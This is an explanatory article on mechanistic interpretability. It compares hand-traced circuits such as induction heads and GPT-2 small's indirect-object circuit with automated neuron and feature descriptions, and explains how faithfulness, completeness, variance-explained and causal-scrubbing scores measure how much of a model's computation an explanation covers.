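# How much of a language model's computation is explained by hand-built circuits and by automated descriptions

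## What are the two ways of explaining a model's internals?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. Nobody writes the rules that the trained model follows. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) explains that researchers know the exact arithmetic of a trained network but not why it produces the behaviour they see.

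Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do. Unlike neuroscientists, they can record every unit in the network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and repeat the experiment on any input. They do this in two main ways. A person can trace by hand the parts that produce one behaviour, or a second language model can write plain-language descriptions of the parts, thousands at a time. Both methods depend on the same few facts about how a transformer, the standard design for language models, turns a sentence into a prediction.

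### From a sentence to a prediction

Most English speakers would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and GPT-2 small does too. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and interpretability researchers still use it because it is small.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each token position then has its own running list, called the residual stream, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel,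 because it does no processing itself but carries whatever one layer passes to a later one. That information stays in the stream unless some layer removes it.

Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. One kind, the attention head, moves information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. At the final "to", a head computes a weight for every position so far and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream at that position. One set of parameters determines the weights and another determines what information the head copies, so a researcher can study the two separately.

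An MLP neuron processes each position separately. It compares the residual stream with a pattern stored in its input weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case gives zero unless the match is good enough. The neuron then adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the function's output, to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the input weights as pattern detectors and the output weights as the values that a detected pattern retrieves.

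After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at "to" by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John. The right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

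Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, the final state is a plain sum:

final residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The model adds each component's output to the embedding, the list of numbers it looked up at the start. The step from this sum to the logits is linear, apart from a rescaling. A researcher can therefore split the logit of "Mary" into contributions from each component and see which heads raise it directly. The split does not reveal heads that work only by influencing later heads, and finding those takes experiments.

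### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Some neurons in a language model stand for one thing, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. This makes the model much harder to understand. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, a single neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

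The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced out like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way can interfere, because reading one also picks up a little of its neighbours, but this is rare when the features seldom occur together. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows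 exponentially with the number of dimensions.

These were toy networks, and Elhage and Hume's group wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A neuron can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Towards Monosemanticity*. A model has a single neuron that can only fire or stay silent, and exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, is present at a time, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly when A is present and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features. Such reasoning, along with failed experiments,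 led the group to give up on building models whose neurons would each respond to a single feature from the start.

They looked for better units inside an ordinary trained model instead. A feature, in this line of work, is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that learns a dictionary of such directions and rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few of them:

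*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength with which that feature is present, which is zero for most features on most inputs. Training penalizes both the squared difference between the activation and the reconstruction and the total strength of the features used. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations as training data, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. The dictionary included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, most of them invisible in any single neuron. A human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which was which. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from that one-layer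 model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use.

It is still uncertain how far features belong to the model and how far they come from the method used to find them. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. They also point out that a network may not use a feature even if someone can describe it well. To learn whether it does, a researcher has to change something inside the model and observe the effect.

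### Ablation and patching

Ablation means switching a component off. Suppose a head at the final "to" copies the name "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. The crudest test replaces the head's output with zeros, but later layers may rely on the output's usual average value, so zeros can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the name. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that the head is passing on a name, but not which name. If the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" then shrinks, the model was relying on the head. If the gap does not shrink, the head may still have mattered, because other components sometimes make up for a missing one.

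Patching replaces one of a model's activations with the activation from a different input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy" and "Paris is in" with "France". A researcher runs the Paris prompt, saves the output of one MLP layer, and inserts it at the same place during a run on the Rome prompt. If the prediction changes to "France", that output carried the information that determined the country. A refinement called path patching limits the swap to chosen connections, such as the direct path from one attention head to the logits. This separates the head's direct effect from its effect through other components.

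### Tracing a circuit by hand

The hand method starts with a behaviour narrow enough to define exactly. Wang and colleagues chose the completion of sentences like the one about Mary and John, which they call indirect object identification. They wrote 15 sentence templates, filled them with random names, places and objects, and made a matching set of sentences without the crucial information. Then they worked backwards from the logits, patching each head in turn and keeping those that changed the answer. They looked at where these heads got their information, guessed what each was doing and designed an experiment to check the guess. They repeated the process for the earlier heads that fed the ones they had found. The result is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. The circuit for this task has 26 attention heads. Finally,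 the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit to check whether it can still do the task. Most of this is skilled labour, and Ferrando and colleagues note that designing the sentences takes considerable effort and that picking out the important components takes human inspection and knowledge of the subject.

### Having a model write the descriptions

The automated method starts from the components. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 passages of text together with a neuron's activations on them, and had it write a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model then used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the description was scored by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. The OpenAI team did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2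 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which is too many for people to describe by hand. The same procedure works for the features of a sparse autoencoder. More recent systems use activation-reading models, which take an activation as input and describe it or answer questions about it. In one variety, the natural language autoencoder, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

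Bills and colleagues' descriptions cover much of the model but explain little about how it works. OpenAI's summary of the work gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences. "Fires on full stops" would be correct either way. A circuit has to settle such questions, at least for the one behaviour it covers, because it includes a claim about what each part passes on to the next. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) soon added to these doubts about the descriptions, reporting high error rates for even the most confident of GPT-4's and little evidence that the neurons had a causal effect on the concepts named in their descriptions.

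### How the two programmes developed

Elhage and Nanda's group brought circuit analysis to language models in December 2021, building on an earlier project that had traced circuits in an image-recognition network. They compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP neurons, when OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 96 layers, and said they had made much less progress on MLP layers than on attention. The circuit in the 12-layer GPT-2 small followed in November 2022. The researchers who found it believed their work was the largest attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end.

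OpenAI turned to automation six months later because inspecting neurons by hand would not work for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. It said it eventually wanted to go beyond labels and automatically find and explain whole circuits. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues, who came from the circuits tradition, also used a language model to describe and score their features.

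Some of the same people have also worked on both approaches. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the indirect-object paper, mostly with researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In October 2024 he and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, launched Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory with Steinhardt as chief executive and Schwettmann as chief scientist. Their founding letter said that existing methods "rely on significant manual labor from human researchers" and proposed using AI agents to work on the problem. Transluce's first tools included a system that writes neuron descriptions and an interface for searching and steering what it finds. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a workshop talk from the same year, Steinhardt rated the descriptions at or slightly above human quality, although the models that wrote them had only 8 billion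 parameters and were cheap to run.

Transluce has since moved further from labelling single neurons. The essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant on tasks that require knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention, and then making what the assistant has learned available to people. It describes sparse features as valuable because humans can inspect them, and does not rely on the older hope that they would undo superposition. By November 2026 Transluce's *Research* page listed a programme to train "Oversight Foundation Models", specialised systems for testing other models and answering questions about their behaviour.

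Supporters of automated description argue that a dangerous behaviour could depend on any part of a very large model, and that people will never analyse enough of it by hand to find the part responsible. Critics reply that a description of every part can still leave out how the parts work together, and that the dangerous behaviour may depend on those interactions.

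## How can the explained share of a model be measured?

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. Each head matters only at certain points in the sentence, so the circuit takes up just 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. Run on its own, it recovers 87% of the model's performance on the task. The task, choosing between two names in one kind of sentence, is a tiny part of what GPT-2 small can do. Saying that the circuit explains a small part of the model, or most of it, makes sense only if we specify which of these quantities we mean. The same applies to coverage, the share of a model that an explanation accounts for.

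### Counting components and behaviours

The simplest measure is the share of components that have a description. OpenAI's team described all the MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL but none of its attention heads. In this measure, a bad description counts as much as a good one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit from that project that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that predicted firing on every "stop" still scored well, because the score depended mostly on predicting when the unit fired and much less on avoiding false alarms. Gao's group found that this problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

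Researchers choose the total number of features when they train a dictionary. Bricken's group settled on 4,096 features for its one-layer model, while Gao's group trained a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4. A second training run on the same model also produces a partly different dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries on GPT-2 from different random starting points. Of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, on average 47 had no counterpart in another run. Even a complete set of feature descriptions therefore covers only one dictionary, and others would fit the same model about as well.

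Researchers can instead count the inputs or behaviours that have an explanation. Nobody has a list of everything a language model can do, so in practice the total is a sample of text. A behaviour that appears in one document in a million then counts for a millionth of the total, however much harm it could do. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

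An average score can also hide mismatches on the inputs an explanation is meant to cover. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the indirect-object circuit one sentence at a time. The circuit matched the full model on average but not on many individual sentences, some of which scored far above 100% or below zero.

### How much of a task a circuit recovers

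Researchers score a circuit by running it with everything else ablated. Let *F*(*M*) be the full model's average score, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, and let *F*(*C*) be the circuit's. Wang's group measured faithfulness as the difference |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, which should be small. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use a ratio instead:

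faithfulness = (*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

Here ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than this ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. It can score above 1, for example if it leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. Whether a score above 1 is a fault depends on the purpose. Mueller's group points out that some researchers want to find the parts that help with a task, while others want every part that affects it, including the harmful ones. The benchmark therefore plots faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and reports two areas. The area under the curve is larger when the circuits contain more of the helpful parts, and the area between the curve and 1 grows with any departure from the full model's behavior.

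The score also depends heavily on how the researcher ablates. Miller's group varied the values that replaced the ablated activations, whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, and which token positions they ablated. Depending on these choices, the score of one fixed circuit ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

Some of this variation arises because the task itself is ambiguous. Miller's group shows this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries no useful information except each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros removes the position information and the model fails. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping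 track of positions is part of the task, and researchers often settle that question without noticing when they choose an ablation.

### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang's group gives the example of a model with two identical circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, that run in parallel and feed into an OR, so the model gets the right answer if either circuit does. A researcher who finds *C*₁ and ablates everything else will see no loss of performance, and so will have no reason to look for *C*₂.

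The test for this is completeness. The researcher removes the same set of components *K* from the circuit and from the full model, and compares what is left:

incompleteness for *K* = |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

The difference between the proposed circuit's score and the full model's score, after *K* is removed from both, should be small for every subset *K* of the circuit. Suppose the full model in the example scores 3 and a model with neither *C*₁ nor *C*₂ scores 0. If *K* is the whole of *C*₁, the proposed circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has *C*₂ and scores 3. The difference of 3 shows that the proposed circuit is missing something.

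Nobody can run this test in full on a large circuit, because 26 heads alone have 67 million subsets. Wang's group tried random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same role, and a greedy search for the worst case, which their circuit failed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a cheaper version that needs only one ablation, that of the whole circuit:

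completeness = (*F*(*M* ∖ *C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅))

The best possible completeness score is 0, which means that the model cannot do the task at all without the circuit. In the example with two circuits, *C*₁ scores 1, the worst result, so this test catches the omission with less computation than the subset test. But it can miss other omissions. Suppose a model needs component *a* and either *b* or *c*, and the proposed circuit consists of *a* and *b*. The circuit is perfectly faithful. Removing it removes *a*, so the model fails and the circuit gets a perfect completeness score of 0, even though *c* is missing. The subset test detects this omission when *K* is *b* alone.

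Minimality guards against the opposite mistake, a circuit padded with parts that do nothing. For each component *v*, the researcher must find some set *K* of other components in the circuit for which this quantity is large:

minimality score = |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

The set *K* accounts for redundancy. If the circuit contains both *C*₁ and *C*₂, removing a component from *C*₁ changes nothing while *C*₂ still works, but that component becomes indispensable once *C*₂ is removed. Published circuits do not always come close to this ideal. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits it examined had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

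### Replacing activations with their explanation

A sparse autoencoder is not tied to one task, so researchers test it on ordinary text. They replace the activation at each token with the autoencoder's reconstruction, let the later layers run as usual, and measure the next-token loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually follow. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, define the share of loss recovered as:

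loss recovered = (*H*₀ − *H*\*) / (*H*₀ − *H*)

*H* is the model's normal loss, *H*\* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and *H*₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. By this formula, the 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2%. Gao's group distrusted this number because zeros in the residual stream do so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction looks good. They instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

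The fraction of variance explained (FVE) does not involve the model's predictions at all. It compares each activation *h* with its reconstruction *ĥ*:

FVE = 1 − average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

The baseline is the mean activation *h̄*, so always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Because the errors are squared, the FVE depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. In many models, a few activations are so large that nearly all of the variance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on one such model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured an FVE of 99.96%, but the same dictionaries left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share *w* of the variance and the dictionary captures it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance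 is about 1/(1 − *w*) times the overall unexplained share, 1 − FVE. For these dictionaries, that factor was about 890.

FVE is also the main score for natural language autoencoders, which rebuild activations from written descriptions. The ones in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reach 0.6 to 0.8. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give, which is different from explaining 70% of the computation. The score covers the activations at one layer and doesn't measure how earlier layers produced them or what later layers do with them. The missing 30% may include whatever determines the model's answer.

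A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in the description are true. Fraser-Taliente's group notes that the reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The group keeps the text readable by other means, including the way it prepares the two models before the main training. Sparse autoencoders have a similar loophole. An infinitely large dictionary that used one feature per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly, but it would be just a list of activations.

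### Looking for known concepts

Another approach is to list concepts that the model probably represents and check how many have a matching feature. Gao's group assembled 61 sets of labelled examples, for concepts such as sentiment and the language of a text, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each label. This tests what the features represent, which FVE does not measure. But a match can be incomplete in ways that are hard to spot. Karvonen's group describes a feature for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, so a more specific feature can fire on some of the words in place of the general one.

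The larger weakness is that the list includes only concepts people have thought of, so the test can't detect that any other concept the model uses is missing. Gao's group concedes that the test makes strong assumptions about which features are natural. Researchers know the complete list of a model's features only for artificial models, such as the one with about 16,000 built-in features that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses to audit six of the standard tests.

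These measures often give conflicting results. Karvonen's group compared more than 200 autoencoders and found that the Matryoshka design was slightly worse than other designs on the usual reconstruction scores but much better at separating concepts.

### One explanation with three scores

The scores can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose the activations at one layer of a small model carry three kinds of information. The token's position in the text accounts for 90% of the variance, the topic for 9%, and finer details, such as which name has already appeared twice, for the last 1%. An automated explanation gets the position and topic exactly right but captures almost none of the details. A researcher rebuilds the activations from this explanation, puts them into the model, and compares the result with the full model and with a baseline that replaces every activation with the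 mean.

| Quantity measured | Full model | Baseline | With the explanation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the activations | 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Next-token loss | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Logit gap between the right and wrong names | 3.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3% |

Each of the three scores is the distance from the baseline to the result with the explanation, divided by the distance from the baseline to the full model. The scores differ because position accounts for most of the variance but helps little in predicting the next word. Topic helps a good deal more, and the choice between two names depends almost entirely on the details. If the researcher had also labelled every neuron in the layer, counting the labelled components would have given a score of 100%.

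### Three levels of depth

Two explanations can cover the same components but differ in depth, meaning how fully they explain how the model works. The shallowest explanations describe what a component responds to. Deeper ones describe what it causes, which Sharkey's group treats as a separate kind of explanation that needs different methods. The deepest describe how the model computes the result. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal theory of this deepest level, in which an explanation is an understandable algorithm that faithfully simplifies the low-level details.

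Researchers at Redwood Research studied a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One of its attention heads responds to whether the nesting depth, the number of parentheses currently open, ever falls below zero. At the next level, the description also includes the head's effect on the verdict. To explain the computation, one must also describe two other heads, which check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. One must also state that the model combines their check with the nesting check, and identify where each head gets its information.

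Most of the measures above test only one of the shallower levels. Scoring a neuron's label by how well it predicts the neuron's activations tests whether the label describes what the neuron responds to. Circuit faithfulness tests what a set of components causes. It can be high even when nobody knows how the components produce their effects, and it is perfect when the circuit is the full model.

### Causal scrubbing

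Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) sets out the strictest of the loss-based tests. Unlike ordinary ablation, which tests only which components matter, it also tests the explanation's claims about what each one computes. The researcher draws the explanation as a diagram and matches each step to a part of the model. If the explanation is right, many activations should be interchangeable, so the procedure swaps as many as the explanation allows.

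Suppose that a model receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and another part, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. Two kinds of swap follow:

- On the input 5, 6, 7, the tester can replace A's activation with the one from 8, 0, 4, because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
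- The tester can replace C's activation with one from any input at all, and can likewise change the second and third numbers that feed into A.

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, making a random permitted swap at each step, so that different parts of the model process different inputs. In the most detailed test of the parenthesis model, a single run combined up to 51 different inputs. The researchers then measure the loss, which should barely change if the explanation is correct. They score the result on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled at random.

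Calling a component unimportant usually means that its activation carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work equally well without it. To test this claim, Redwood's researchers replace the activation with one from a random other input rather than with zeros or an average. This keeps the values in their usual range and removes only their connection to the current input.

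When causal scrubbing was applied to the parenthesis model, an explanation that specified where the two counting heads get their information scored 88%. One that did the same for the nesting head scored 84%, and one that specified both scored 72%. The most specific explanation scored lowest because each added claim permits more swaps, which create more chances to fail. An explanation under which everything in the model might matter would permit no swaps and score 100%. Causal scrubbing scores are therefore hard to compare unless the explanations are about equally specific.

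A high score does not guarantee a correct explanation either. The test cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out the parts of the model that suppress an answer. One of the method's developers later called it by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But in a comment a few months after publication, one of the developers wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." That developer proposed using the scores to search for explanations, then judging them by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

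## What do induction heads and the indirect-object circuit explain?

Induction heads are attention heads that raise the probability of token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. For example, GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy" when it receives only the token "N", but it assigns "athan" a much higher probability when it receives "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where "athan" followed the first "N".

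Induction heads and the indirect-object circuit are two of the best-known mechanisms found by hand. The induction mechanism is simple and can act on almost any text, while the indirect-object circuit has many more parts but covers only one kind of sentence.

### How an induction head works

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the Nathan example, they work as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head acts at the position of "athan". It attends to the position just before, which means that it gives that position most of its weight. It then adds information to the residual stream at "athan" that amounts to "the token before this one was N".
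2. In a later layer, the induction head acts at the second "N". It compares the current token with the information that the previous-token head left at each earlier position. The best match is at "athan", so the induction head attends there.
3. The induction head copies "athan" into the residual stream at the second "N", which raises the logit of "athan" as the next token.

One head could not do this alone, because the weight it gives to a position depends only on the residual stream at that position and at the current one. The stream at "athan" contains no information about the previous token until another head adds it.

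Researchers at Anthropic found this mechanism in 2021 in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP neurons, and traced it through the model's parameters. The rule works for any two tokens, so it also works on nonsense. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) to define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and make the model more likely to predict it.

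Olsson's group proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning here means that a model predicts later tokens better because it has more preceding text to use. The group measured it in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th.

Part of the evidence was timing. In every model with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never improved much. The researchers then changed the design so that each position carried some information about the token before it, which made the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then learned to use the context, and larger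 models did so earlier than before.

The strongest evidence came from small models without MLPs, where ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The same experiment on small models with MLPs gave only suggestive evidence, and the group did not run it on its largest models because it would have taken too much compute. The group rated its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational. It acknowledged that this learning could instead come from other mechanisms built from several heads, which may form at the same time as induction heads and matter more as models grow.

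### Induction heads in larger models

Later ablations support a narrower claim. In-context learning also commonly means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both kinds of in-context learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then set one head's activation to its average over intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

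Ablating the function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. Ablating the induction heads also reduced it, but some heads score highly as both types. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Earlier studies may therefore have attributed to induction heads an effect that came from heads playing both roles. On the measure that Olsson's group had used, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew.

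Many function-vector heads behaved as induction heads early in training and changed later, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, which eventually replaces it.

Other experiments also indicate that induction heads matter, but don't show that they account for most of the computation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablating every induction head in three models and testing them on synthetic sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while the model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports heads with high induction scores in all eight small open models it examines. In these models, ablating the MLP layer next to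 the strongest induction head did at least as much damage as ablating the head. In the smallest model, ablating the MLP layer lowered a copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing with token position, while the damage from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off. This is consistent with induction heads mainly helping a model reuse a long text, since a longer text contains more patterns to repeat.

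### How much of induction the standard account explains

An ablation can show that induction heads matter without confirming how they work. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research tested the standard account of how they work on a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers measured the model's loss on predictions that follow tokens after which repeated patterns are especially useful. Replacing the output of the model's two induction heads with their output on an unrelated text raised this loss from 0.160 to 0.213. An explanation's score is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that it closes.

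The standard account makes three claims about what the induction heads read. Redwood's researchers imposed each one separately by swapping in information from an unrelated text everywhere else:

- When the content that the heads copied came only from the token itself, the model recovered 90% of the gap.
- When the information for matching at earlier positions came only from the previous-token head, it recovered 79%.
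- When the information for matching at the current position came only from the current token, it recovered 51%.

With all three claims imposed together, the model recovered 35%. The result did not surprise the researchers. They had asked some contributors to the induction-heads paper to guess the number in advance, and the guesses were close.

The missing part was a collection of details. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads use both the changed version and the original. Adding this to the hypothesis raised the score to 62%. The induction heads also match on the last three tokens rather than one, and including that raised the score to 76%. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, and treating them as if they attended only to the current position raised it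 to 86%. The final account is still fairly specific but much harder to state than the three steps above.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with a stricter test on a model of the same design. It used all tokens of ordinary text and compared the loss token by token, so an improvement on one token could not cancel a failure on another. The standard account scored 28.2%, and a refined one scored 73.5%.

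The last large improvement came from a second behaviour in one of the two induction heads. The head also raises the probability of words that have appeared before, even when no pattern is repeating, and especially for words that tend to recur. Goldowsky-Dill's group called this "parroting". Even in this model, which had only 16 attention heads, the label "induction head" described what the head does on repeated sequences but left out much of its effect on ordinary text.

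### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted a more natural behaviour that was still simple enough to have an understandable algorithm. A model can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. In GPT-2 small, seven kinds of attention head carry out these steps. The table lists them roughly in the order they act.

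| Kind of head | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | Marks "went" as the token after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
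| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | Raises the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are gone |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the second clause, John. Wang's group found the heads in reverse order, by path patching back from the logits. Replacing the direct contribution of any of three heads near the end of the model made the gap between "Mary" and "John" much smaller, while replacing the direct contribution of either of two other heads made the gap larger.

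The three heads that helped, called name movers, gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang's group computed what each would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In the same test, the two harmful heads made the names they attended to less likely. The group guessed that these negative heads make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

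The researchers also examined why the name movers copy "Mary" rather than "John". An attention head attends to earlier positions according to how well their keys match a query computed at the current position. The researchers therefore patched the paths that lead into the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered, the S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

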